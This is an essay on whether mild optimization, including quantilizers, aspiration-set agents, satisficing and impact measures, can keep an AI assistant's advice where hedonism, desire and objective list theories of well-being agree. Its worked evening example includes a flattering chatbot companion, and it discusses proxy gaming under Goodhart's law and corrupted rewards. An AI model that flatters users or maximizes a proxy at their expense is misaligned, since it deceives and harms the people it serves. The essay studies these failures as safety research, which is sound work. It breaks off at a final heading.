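# Whether mild optimization can keep an AI assistant where theories of well-being agree

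## Three theories of well-being and three kinds of restraint

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is what is good for a person in itself. Money and medicine benefit people through what they lead to, while a theory of well-being is an account of which things are good for people in themselves. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, grouped these theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, and most philosophers have kept this grouping. The three kinds of theory favor the same option in most everyday choices but opposite options in some. These disagreements matter more once software starts recommending how people should spend their time, because an AI assistant that suggests a book, a phone call or a way to pass the evening works from some measure of what is good for its user. Researchers in AI safety have proposed that AI systems should pursue such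 measures only to a limited extent rather than maximize them. What the theories claim and what exactly the assistant holds back from determine whether this restraint keeps it away from the choices on which the theories disagree, and what its users lose as a result.

### The theories

Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant rather than unpleasant experience. Pleasant experiences include solving a problem and reading a tragedy as well as eating and drinking. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the examples of friendship, a university degree and a lottery win, which on this theory are good for someone only because they add to that person's pleasure or reduce their pain. The theory is appealing because it is hard to see how an event could make someone's life better or worse without affecting their experience. Jeremy Bentham, the classical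 utilitarian, measured pleasures almost entirely by how long they last and how intense they are. In a thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, this measure implies that an oyster with only faint pleasure, if it lived long enough, would have a better life than a fulfilled human being who dies at eighty. Some people accept this conclusion. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid it by ranking some pleasures as higher in quality, but critics have long objected that this is no longer hedonism.

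A desire theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are actually satisfied, whether or not the person knows it. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) gives the example of a person who wants to have climbed Everest and gains nothing from falsely believing that they have. Parfit similarly argues that someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off when others deceive them, even if they never find out. Desire theorists must also decide which desires count. Parfit imagines a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but leaves you every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. If we add up satisfied desires, addiction has improved your life, which Parfit finds implausible. One version of the theory avoids this result by counting only global desires, which are about a life, or a good stretch of it, as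 a whole. Most people have a global desire not to be an addict. Other theorists count the desires a person would have if fully informed. The choice matters for software because a log of what a user opens each morning mostly records local desires rather than global ones.

Objective list theories hold that several things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whatever the person's attitude to them. Parfit's sample list also includes developing one's abilities and being aware of true beauty, and it comes with a list of bad things, such as being deceived or manipulated. Many lists also include pleasure. A desire theorist can agree that deception is bad for people, but thinks it is bad because people do not want it, while a list theorist thinks people do not want it because it is bad. One worry, which comes up in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), is that on objective list theories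 something could benefit a person who is completely indifferent to it. Another is who decides what goes on the list. Some list theorists reduce this problem by including autonomy.

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine about which the theories disagree. It would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank without knowing it. If life on the machine is more pleasant, hedonism implies that plugging in is better for you. A desire theory implies the opposite for most people, since they want to write the novel and not just to have the experience of writing it. (Someone who cared only about how life feels would lose nothing.) An objective list theory also implies that plugging in is worse, because the friends and the achievement are missing, unless pleasure weighs very heavily on the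 list. Many philosophers think this case refutes hedonism. Hedonists can reply that the aversion to plugging in is a useful habit, because people who value real activities for their own sake probably end up with more pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats quickly dismissing hedonism because of this one case as bad method, which seems fair. The designer of an assistant can still learn from the case without settling the dispute, since it is a clear example of a choice where pleasure conflicts with nearly everything else.

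### An evening with four options

A flattering chatbot resembles the experience machine on a small scale. Suppose a user asks an assistant what to do tonight and does whichever of four things it suggests. The numbers below are invented. Each score is how much better or worse the option is than the user's usual evening at home, according to the theory heading the column. The base probability is how often people like this user would choose the option without prompting.

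| Option | Base probability | Pleasure (hedonism) | Desire | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual evening at home | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calling a friend | 37% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A flattering chatbot companion | 2% | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| A choir the user has long meant to join | 1% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The companion is by far the most pleasant option. It scores below zero on the desire theory because this user wants the company of people who mean what they say. It scores even lower on the objective list theory because its flattery counts as a kind of deception and an evening with it takes the place of friendship.

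The four options form six pairs. All three theories agree on the three pairs that exclude the companion: the choir is better than calling a friend, and calling a friend is better than staying at home. In each of the three pairs that include the companion, hedonism gives a different ranking from the other two theories. Strictly, the theories disagree about comparisons, so the disagreement over home and the companion involves both options equally. The companion is called the "contested option" because removing it, and no other single option, leaves a menu that all three theories rank in the same order. Home, friend and choir make up the region of agreement. Which option is contested can change with the menu. For example, all three theories would presumably rank the companion above an evening of untreated toothache.

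*Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on combining rival ethical theories, includes a formal version of this pairwise unanimity, called the weak Pareto principle. If every theory ranks option b above option a, the combined ranking must also put b above a. If even one theory does not rank b above a, the principle requires nothing. This requirement seems modest, but the paper identifies a class of methods that violate it by letting the context change how much weight each theory gets.

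The choir is the best of the uncontested options on every theory. It is also the least likely option in the table, half as likely as the companion, so a rule that removed the least common evenings would remove the choir first.

### The size of a disagreement

Everything so far has used only the order of the scores. We need a common scale to judge how large a disagreement is or to weigh one theory's gain against another's loss, and the choice of scale can change which option comes out best. If we average the three columns as they stand, the companion gets 0, the same as staying at home, and the choir gets about 1.23. If we measure pleasure in units a quarter the size, every pleasure score is four times as large, so the companion's average rises to 3 and the choir's to about 2.73. The companion now has the highest average, even though each theory ranks the options as before and the same three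 comparisons are contested.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same difficulty in an assistant-like setting. The obvious way to train an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right is to reward it with the sum of the theories' scores, each weighted by the theory's probability. But if one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets a million times the influence it should. William MacAskill asks the underlying question, "For which theory is there more at stake?", in a passage quoted in *Making decisions under moral uncertainty*.

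Philosophers have tried to set a common scale and mostly failed. Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best and worst options in any given choice as equally far apart on every theory. In the evening example, when the companion is available, pleasure runs from 0 to 3 and the objective list from −2 to 1, so a point of pleasure is worth a point on the list. Without the companion, the ranges shrink to 1.5 and 1, so a point of pleasure is worth only two thirds of a point on the list. The exchange rate between two theories of the good life should not depend on whether an app is available tonight. Worse, as Tarsney notes in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, because the rates change from choice to choice, Lockhart's rule can require an option that is worse than some alternative on every theory being considered.

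Tarsney's own proposal is more modest, and it works fairly well for part of the problem. Take someone who is sure that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does. The theory that values both already specifies how much beauty is worth one unit of pleasure, so pleasure can serve as the common unit. If the pleasure-only theory has probability p, an option is worth its pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty, with beauty measured in units that the second theory considers equal to one unit of pleasure. Tarsney is writing about moral theories, but his proposal extends easily to hedonism and an objective list that includes pleasure. The extension fails if the two theories value pleasure on different grounds, for example if its value is a fact of the universe on one theory and pleasure is merely something we happen to care about on the other. Desire theories are harder to include because on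 them pleasure counts only so far as the person wants it, so there may be no item that all three theories value to the same degree. Some philosophers think the general problem has no solution; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* entry lists Brian Hedden among them.

So the table depends on the assumption that a point means the same thing in every column, which nothing in the table can justify. If the assumption is false, the table can still be used to identify which options are contested, but not to measure how badly the theories disagree.

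### What the assistant optimizes

An assistant cannot observe any of the three columns. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* points out that no instrument measures pleasure, so researchers use proxies such as self-report. An assistant's proxy is the score it optimizes, perhaps user ratings or predicted enjoyment. Recommender systems tend to optimize short-term reward, partly because the signal they get is users' immediate reactions.

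*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) is about what happens when people or machines optimize a proxy for a goal. It expresses the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ (xi) is the discrepancy between the two. The paper's formula has one goal, but this report extends it by substituting each of three theories of well-being for that goal, which gives three goals and three discrepancies. If hedonism is true and the proxy is predicted enjoyment, ξ is just forecasting error. If a desire theory is true, ξ also includes everything the user wants that isn't reflected in their enjoyment.

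A proxy can seem accurate and still fail when a system maximizes it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a text generator with three possible outputs. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4. The proxy combines acceptability with a spurious feature that is strong in the rare output, and it scores the three outputs at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, and they make up 98% of what the generator normally produces. But if the generator maximizes the proxy, it produces only the rare output, and average acceptability falls from about 0.74 to 0.4.

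The evening example is similar to the text generator example. The proxy, predicted enjoyment, ranks home, friend and choir in the same order as all three theories do. Those options also cover 98% of the base distribution, the probabilities with which a trusted source (ordinary people, or a model imitating them) would choose each action. A developer who checked the proxy against ordinary evenings would find almost nothing wrong with it, but it ranks the companion highest. Unlike the text generator's rare output, which is worse by stipulation, the companion is worse only if hedonism is false.

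### Where an assistant can hold back

Mild optimization means improving a proxy while deliberately stopping short of its maximum. Taylor and colleagues (2016) described the aim as getting a system to "not try so hard", and they showed why a modest target is not enough. A powerful system told to make 1,000 paperclips may spend every resource it has on making sure that there are 1,000. They also observed that many systems of the time were mild only because they were weak.

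The restraint can apply when the system picks an action. A quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, so it favours high-scoring actions without always choosing the highest-scoring one. One base distribution suggested in *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives each action the probability that a person would choose it.

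Restraint can also come earlier, during training. A policy is a system's rule for how likely it is to give each response in each situation, and training on a proxy moves the policy step by step away from where it began. Developers can limit this movement by stopping early, which Taylor and colleagues count as an ad hoc form of mild optimization. They can also add a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ.

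Designers could also limit what happens to the user, however the assistant arrived at its suggestion. The most similar existing technique is the impact measure. In the version that Taylor and colleagues describe, designers choose a few features of the world, predict how those would turn out if the system did nothing, and penalize the system for the difference its actions make. This penalizes wanted effects too. A system that builds someone a house could lower its penalty by keeping the owner out of it. Joining a choir would score badly on such a measure, since it brings new friends and takes up an evening a week. It would score better if the measure compared the result with ordinary lives instead of the user's current life, because many ordinary lives include a weekly rehearsal.

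An assistant can therefore fully satisfy a limit on its actions and still violate a limit on its effects. Suggesting an app is about as typical as an assistant's actions get. But if the assistant suggests the companion every night for a year, and the user keeps going back to it while friends gradually stop calling, the user's life ends up outside the ordinary range even though each suggestion was typical.

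## The case for keeping people's lives within the ordinary range

A limit on what happens to the user makes sense only if it is good for the user's life to stay ordinary. The main reason to think so is that hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories largely agree about ordinary lives. Utilitarian philosophers sometimes cite this agreement to reassure readers that practical advice need not wait for the right theory of well-being, and they can explain why the theories agree. People tend to want worthwhile things, such as friends and interesting work, and they tend to be happier when they get what they want. When something turns out to feel good, they often come to want it more. That is why all three theories tend to count an evening with a friend as good, since it is usually pleasant and wanted, and appears on most objective lists.

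These explanations depend on how people currently get their pleasures. Someone who would enjoy having a friend usually has to make one first, which takes effort and another person. Technology can remove that requirement, and the same philosophers think the theories could matter more in practice as people get better at manipulating their own minds. One of their examples is the choice of whether to engineer our descendants to feel bliss while being totally passive. A hedonist could think this was good for them, while an objective list theorist would say it deprived them of most of what makes a life good. The flattering companion in the evening example is a small-scale version of this, since it provides the pleasure of company without another person.

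An assistant might therefore avoid taking sides between theories of well-being by keeping people's lives within the range where pleasure, desire and worthwhile things are still connected in the usual ways. How much this helps depends on how the theories disagree outside that range.

### Tails that come apart

Two measures can be closely correlated overall and still be highest for different people or things. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives the example of basketball. Height helps, but many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player and do not play in the NBA. If we plot two correlated measures against each other, the points usually form a rough ellipse. An ellipse has no corner at the top right, so its highest and rightmost points are different.

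Lewis explains this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Among ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence (the standard deviation is the usual unit for distance from the average), we would not expect any to be even two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness. But there are about 500 people at three standard deviations in intelligence, and some of them will also be two above average in conscientiousness. Their two scores add up to five, compared with about four for a typical member of the smartest group. So the richest person is probably not the smartest, even though more intelligence never reduces wealth in this model.

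When both measures follow a normal distribution with correlation r, someone who is m standard deviations above average on one is r × m above average on the other, in expectation. With a correlation of 0.5, +4 on one measure means +2 on the other. (Lewis calls the 0.5 an R-square and says that it accounts for half the variance. The calculation actually uses r itself, and its square is a quarter.)

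We can apply Lewis's formula to theories of well-being, which Lewis does not discuss, by letting the two measures be pleasure and desire satisfaction. The result does not support restraint. At a correlation of 0.5, if an assistant picks an option four standard deviations above average in pleasure, desire satisfaction is two above average in expectation. If it stops at two, desire satisfaction is only one above. The chance that desire satisfaction is below average also falls, from about 12% at two standard deviations of pleasure to about 1% at four. An assistant that cared only about desire satisfaction but could see only pleasure should therefore still choose the most pleasant option it could find. Lewis gives similar advice about charities: the one with the best estimate is unlikely to be the best, but it is still the best bet.

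In the ellipse, pleasure and desire satisfaction are as likely to disagree about the order of two ordinary options as of two extraordinary ones that are equally far apart in pleasure. If two evenings differ by half a standard deviation in pleasure, the chance that they come in the opposite order on desire satisfaction is about 42%, whether both evenings are average or both are extraordinary. If they differ by four standard deviations, the chance is about 5%.

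### Lines that go opposite ways

In 2018, Scott Alexander built on Lewis's post in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, on Slate Star Codex. He starts from surveys in which the top-ranked country depends on which question about happiness is asked, and he explains this by how people learn words. A child hears that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner with chronic pain is sad. These cases leave open whether happiness means feeling good or rating one's life highly, because the millionaire does both and the prisoner does neither. Two children can learn slightly different concepts from the same cases and give the same answers for years. They discover the difference only when they have to compare someone who feels very good with someone who rates their life very highly.

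Alexander thinks moral concepts work the same way. People learn them from ordinary cases, where giving to charity is right and stealing from the poor is wrong under every moral system. In his caricature of these systems taken to extremes, utilitarianism requires us to tile the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality requires us to spend our time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

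He then begins to doubt the ellipse. People with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but a religious believer would consider a universe of euphoric nervous tissue an abomination, not a second choice. He suggests the San Francisco Bay Area rail map as a better picture. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which one you take. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

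The evening example resembles the rail map on a small scale. If we leave out the companion and weight the other evenings by their base probabilities, the correlation between the pleasure and objective list columns is above 0.99. Adding the companion back at its base probability of 2% changes the correlation to −0.35. (Rescaling a column doesn't change the correlation, so we don't need an exchange rate between the theories to get this result.) Someone who had seen only ordinary evenings would conclude that pleasure was an almost perfect guide to the objective list.

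Stopping early can help a great deal on a map like this. From home to the friend to the choir, pleasure and the scores on both other theories rise together. From the choir to the companion, pleasure rises from 1.5 to 3, while the desire score falls from 1.2 to −1 and the list score from 1 to −2. A hedonist would still regret stopping at the choir, but stopping there prevents a large loss on the other two theories. On the ellipse, by contrast, stopping early lowers the expected score on every theory.

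Alexander describes this problem but does not propose mild optimization or any other remedy. He ends by saying that we are lucky to have stayed, so far, in situations where our concepts work. In the comments, one reader drew the practical lesson that we should "stay in the ellipsis" and stick to things that at least a few moral systems consider good. Another replied that this is a good rule for anyone who lacks the power to carry out extreme choices, which means everyone now alive, but a problematic one for beings with the power to reshape the world. This reply is hard to apply to an assistant, which may have little power over the world but a good deal of power over how one person spends the evening.

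He also says that the problem exists only for people who, like him, think morality depends on what we mean by it, and that anyone who believes in moral facts should "just do the thing that's actually ethical." That seems too quick, because the advice is useful only to someone who knows which theory is right. Someone who believes there is a fact about well-being but is unsure what it is has the same reason to be careful after West Oakland.

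The Slate Star Codex essay supports the rail map with examples in which someone with nearly unlimited power follows a moral system to its limit. The closest equivalent for theories of well-being is the experience machine, which can give someone as much pleasure as they like but no friends. These cases make it plausible that the theories diverge somewhere. They give little idea of whether an assistant would reach that point by having someone talk to a chatbot every night or only by putting them in the machine for life.

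### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize it. Researchers who study the law have named both of Alexander's pictures. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. They identify it with Lewis's "tails coming apart" and consider it unavoidable for any inexact proxy. It is also fairly harmless. The top-scoring option will be worse than its score suggests, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a Bayesian estimate can correct for this by moving high scores back towards typical values. However, such estimates are often too hard to compute, and they are only as good as the assumptions behind them.

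Extremal Goodhart is closer to the rail map. Optimization moves the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the model was too simple and left out terms that were small in the observed cases but are large elsewhere. It can also happen because the underlying process changes. For example, wind speed depends on height differently below and above the atmospheric boundary layer. Manheim and Garrabrant write this change of regime as a goal G that equals M + x when the proxy M is at or below a threshold a, and M + y when M is above it.

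Their formula describes a milder failure than the rail map does. If y is lower than x, crossing the threshold lowers the goal by x − y once, and after that raising the proxy raises the goal again, so a strong enough optimizer would eventually recover the loss. On the rail map, the train keeps moving away from where you wanted to go. To match that, the slope of the goal has to change sign at the threshold, as it does if the goal equals M up to the threshold and 2a − M beyond it. With this second formula, further optimization past the threshold keeps lowering the goal.

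A reversal is possible even without a junction. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, only a very weak form of Goodhart's law appears. The result can differ if the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the average. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. Roughly, nearly all the very highest scores come from enormous errors, and the few excellent options among the top scorers rank lower. So if predicted enjoyment occasionally overstates what is good for a person by a huge amount, stopping early could help even where no theory of well-being changes direction.

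*Embedded Agency* comes closest to making the general case for keeping lives ordinary. Typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy stops tracking its target at extreme values, and optimizing too hard produces atypical outputs. The failure may also come with little or no warning, because a proxy can look fine while optimization is weak. Tests of an assistant that optimizes weakly might therefore provide no evidence of what a version that optimizes harder would recommend.

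Two other kinds of failure can occur within ordinary life. In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. Suppose choir members are less lonely than other people only because sociable people join choirs. An assistant that sends a shy user to rehearsals will do nothing for their loneliness, even though choir practice is a normal way to spend an evening. In adversarial Goodhart, someone else manipulates the proxy. A company that sells companions and knows that assistants recommend what people enjoy has a reason to make its product more enjoyable, and also more common. If a third of the population spent their evenings with a companion, doing so would be ordinary.

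According to *Embedded Agency*, Goodhart failures tend to appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. If this is right, an assistant can be mild enough to avoid extremal failures and still run into causal ones. Keeping people's lives ordinary mainly protects against extremal failures, so the case for it is strong to the extent that theories of well-being agree about ordinary lives and diverge about extreme ones.

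### Aiming for enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that real decision-makers "satisfice". According to *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026), this means they set a minimum level for each thing they care about and require an option to meet every minimum. Simon's reason was that real organisms have too little information and computing power to find the best option. Reinhard Selten added that someone facing an unfamiliar problem must also decide how long to think about it, then how long to think about that decision, and so on. The philosopher Michael Slote later defended the stronger claim that a person who has enough can reasonably turn down something better, even when accepting it would require no sacrifice.

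Satisficing treats a good-enough life differently from one that falls short. In the learning rule that *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines, the value of an action is its share of past trials multiplied by how far it exceeds or misses the aspiration level. If evenings at home exceed the level, habit adds to their value and the learner tends to stick with them. If they miss it, the learner tries other things, because habit now lowers their value. When the level is too high, the learner keeps exploring and never settles on anything. An assistant that worked this way would leave a contented user mostly alone and keep making suggestions to an unhappy one.

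But a minimum does not keep anyone's life ordinary. If the only criterion is a pleasure score of at least 1, the companion passes easily and a satisficer can pick it. Minimums on all three theories would exclude the companion, at least if the assistant could measure desire satisfaction and the items on the list. Upper limits add protection where those measurements are poor. An upper limit on pleasure can simply reflect doubt about whatever produces a score above it. Although such a limit sounds perverse, especially to a hedonist, it need not imply that too much pleasure is bad for people.

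Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and several co-authors have worked on systems that aim for ranges of this kind. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent with several measures, none of which it has to maximize, and an "aspiration set" of acceptable totals. The paper's example is an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The agent never adds the measures up into one score. This is attractive for theories of well-being, because there is no agreed way to convert a score on one theory into a score on another, although the paper does not discuss them. In the evening example, we could ask for a score between 0.2 and 2 in every column. Calling a friend and going to the choir both qualify. The usual evening at home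 falls short, and the companion is outside the range in all three columns.

The agent has a model of its environment, which consists of a finite number of situations that never repeat, and it plans as follows.

1. It works out which totals it can still reach. The exact set is complicated, so the agent approximates it with a simple shape, which for two measures is a triangle. Each corner is the average result of following one fixed reference policy, and d measures require d + 1 of these.
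2. In its current situation it picks one candidate action freely. It also picks one candidate in the direction of each corner, to pull the average back if the free choice would take it off target.
3. For each candidate it shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until the set contains only totals that are reachable after that action.
4. It calculates probabilities for the candidates so that on average they keep it within the original set, and it makes the freely chosen action as likely as possible.
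5. It draws an action at random with those probabilities, sees what happens, adjusts its aspirations to the new situation and repeats the process.

If the model of the environment is correct and the aspiration was achievable at the start, the algorithm guarantees that the expected total falls within the set. Dima and colleagues could not prove how many policies the agent has to try before it finds suitable corners. But in 1,000 simulations for each number of measures, d, from one to eight, the agent tried fewer than 2d + 1 policies on average.

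The guarantee covers the average across evenings, not each evening. Suppose the assistant recommends the choir four evenings out of five and the companion on the fifth. The average scores are 1.8 for pleasure, 0.76 for desire and 0.4 for the objective list, all between 0.2 and 2. So the assistant can meet an aspiration that seemed to exclude the companion while recommending it once or twice a week, because the choir evenings offset the companion evenings in the average.

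Because step 2 leaves the choice of candidate free, one possible repair is to prefer actions that make the total vary less. That would count against the companion, whose scores are far from the others. It would also bring back some of the trouble with the system that Taylor and colleagues imagined, which spends everything it has on making sure that there are 1,000 paperclips. An agent that aims only for the right average gains nothing from making sure, but one that also aims for low variance does. To limit dangers of this general kind, Dima and colleagues suggest letting safety criteria influence a partly random choice instead of having the agent simply minimize or maximize them.

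Another repair is to use the probabilities of events as measures. For example, a designer could require the chance of an evening with a companion to stay below 5%, and the same algorithm would apply. This works only for choices that the designer has already listed as contested. The paper also suggests that the agent could prefer actions close to a default policy, as measured by KL divergence. The agent might learn that policy by watching people do similar tasks. This limits what the assistant does, but typical actions can still add up to an unusual life, as with the nightly suggestion of an app. Some researchers doubt that limiting optimization is worthwhile at all, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limits on how hard a system optimizes when it runs will reduce performance too much.

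Developers also guide their assistants with written principles. In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, to describe how the company wants its assistant Claude to behave. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should serve people's long-term well-being without imposing its own idea of what is good for them. To do this, Claude can draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about how to be "a positive presence in someone's life". According to the document, people often see flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as corrosive, and various forms of paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. It says they generally see honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth as signs of real care.

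This passage appeals to something like the overlap between theories, since people who disagree about what well-being is can agree about most of that list. On these grounds, Claude could decline to push the flattering companion without deciding whether hedonism is true. But the passage is about how Claude should treat people, and it sets no ordinary range for their lives. Good advice from an honest friend could lead a user to a very unusual life.

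### Whose life is ordinary

The ordinary range could be based on other people's lives or on the user's own past, and the two give different answers in the evening example. Many people spend an evening a week on a rehearsal or something like it, so the choir is well within the range of ordinary lives. The user has meant to join but never has, so a range based on their past evenings would exclude it. An assistant that measured departures from the user's own past could therefore find the choir as suspicious as the companion, even though all three theories rank the choir as the best of the uncontested options.

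The user's past is also a poor reference for anyone whose life is going badly. For someone with chronic pain, an end to the pain would be a large departure, but presumably an improvement according to every theory. People may prefer what they are used to, though some of that preference may be status quo bias. The range can also drift if the assistant keeps updating it, because a few months of evenings with the companion will make the companion part of the user's normal life. Fixing the reference at the start avoids this, but it ties a fifty-year-old to the habits they had when they signed up.

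Other people's lives provide a more stable reference, though the company with the popular companion could still shift it. But suppose a designer describes lives by twenty independent features, such as hours of sleep, time spent alone and money spent on hobbies, and counts the middle 95% on each as ordinary. Only about 36% of people are ordinary on all twenty (0.95 to the power of 20). With fifty features, it is about 8%. Real features are correlated, so the true shares would probably be higher, but with enough detail most people are still unusual in some way. A designer could use fewer features or allow a few departures, but either choice lets some strange lives through, and no level of detail obviously captures what we want "ordinary" to mean.

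A designer could also compare the user with similar people, which is how the base probabilities in the evening example work. This helps with obvious differences, so night-shift workers would no longer look strange for sleeping at noon. But someone has to decide what makes people similar, and if that definition includes enough details about the user, the comparison is again with the user's own past.

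### Unusual people

An assistant that keeps people within a range drawn from other people's lives could push unusual people towards conformity. For most people, the theories clearly agree that calling a friend is good. They disagree about a committed hermit who wants solitude and enjoys it, because friendship is on the objective list but the hermit neither wants nor enjoys the call. An assistant that nudged the hermit towards a normal social life would be siding with an objective list theory against the other two theories, while appearing to take no side. The same could happen to a monk, or to a mathematician who happily works through every weekend. The argument for ordinary lives assumes that what is typical for the population is also what the theories agree on for each person, and this assumption is weakest for the people the range would affect most.

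The harm could also spread beyond the person being advised. A human adviser with conventional tastes influences a few people, but one assistant may advise millions. If it moved each of them slightly towards the average, the range of ordinary lives would narrow. An assistant that measured people against this narrower range would then treat even more of them as unusual.

One reply is that the person can set the range, as in the design of Dima and colleagues, where the user specifies the aspiration set. The hermit could ask for very little company and a lot of quiet, and the agent would still be a mild optimizer because it would aim for that without trying to maximize quiet. Askell and colleagues take a similar view of personal choices. If someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs.

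The reply mostly answers the charge of conformity, but it gives up some of the neutrality that made ordinary lives attractive. Letting users set the range gives priority to what they want, which a desire theorist will accept more easily than a list theorist. It also raises the desire theorist's problem of which desires count. A user who sets the range after months with the companion may ask for more of it, much as the person in Parfit's example wakes every morning wanting another dose of the drug. Askell and colleagues address a related case by counting reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. The same test could apply to ranges. It would probably rule out many that users had drifted into, but not one chosen by a convinced hedonist who had thought carefully about the companion and still wanted it every night.

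## The case for quantilizers, which choose at random among the better ordinary actions

An assistant can draw on how people ordinarily live without holding its users to ordinary lives. A quantilizer, a design that Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed in 2015, treats the things people ordinarily do as a pool of suggestions and picks at random from the better ones. Nobody has to decide whether the user's resulting life is ordinary, because the restraint applies only to how the assistant picks. The design also limits expected losses, whichever theory of well-being is true. How useful that limit is depends on what is in the pool and how selective the assistant is.

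### How a quantilizer chooses

In the evening example, with predicted enjoyment as the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 works as follows.

1. It starts from the base distribution: 60% for home, 37% for calling a friend, 2% for the companion and 1% for the choir.
2. It ranks the options by the proxy, which puts the companion first, then the choir, the friend and home.
3. It goes down the ranking and keeps options until their base probabilities add up to q. The companion and the choir use up 3 of the 10 percentage points, so it keeps only 7 of the friend's 37 points and none of home's.
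4. It picks at random in proportion to the points it has kept. The companion gets a 20% chance, the choir 10% and the friend 70%.

When q = 1, the agent drops no actions and imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer. On this menu, that happens once q falls to 0.02, because the companion alone then fills the quota.

The fraction q is a share of what people do. A rule that instead allowed any option scoring within 10% of the best one would give no protection here. The companion scores 3 and the choir 1.5, so only the companion would qualify.

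The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates the idea with a system that has to cure cancer. The system could reduce cancer deaths by making people die of something else first. This plan might score highly under a badly written goal, but people trying to cure cancer would almost never choose it, so a quantilizer that draws on their choices is unlikely to choose it either.

### Why the expected loss is limited

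Write γ(a) for the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer keeps at most γ(a) of the action and then divides by q so that everything it has kept adds up to 1. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

With q = 0.1, no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

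expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ.

A 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times as much expected harm as an agent that copies the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much. The designer does not have to know which actions are harmful or how harmful they are. *Embedded Agency* compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. You will probably be fine, even without inspecting any. Someone who searches the heap for the most extreme apple by a faulty standard may end up choosing only among bad ones.

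The argument fails if c can be negative because it counts benefits as well as costs. The inequality limits how much more common the quantilizer can make an action, but the quantilizer can still make an action much rarer or drop it completely. The inequality therefore limits how much harms can grow but does not protect any benefit.

Taylor also proved that no other method does better under the same restriction. Suppose an agent's expected cost must stay within 1/q times the base cost, whatever the cost function is. The cost function could be zero for every action but one, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score within that limit by raising the top-ranked action to its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

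*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, has a related result for an agent in a world where the reported reward is false in some places. The agent wanders until it has visited every place, then picks one at random from those whose reported reward meets a threshold, and stays there. Its average loss is close to zero if false rewards are rare. The best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of places with false rewards, which is 0.9 if the fraction is one in a hundred and 0.99 if it is one in ten thousand. A designer who doesn't know the fraction has to guess the threshold.

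Random choice also gives some protection against the company with the popular companion. The company can move its product to the top of the ranking by making it more enjoyable, but this cannot push the assistant's probability of suggesting it above γ/q. To raise that limit, the company has to get more people to use the companion.

### One limit for every theory of well-being

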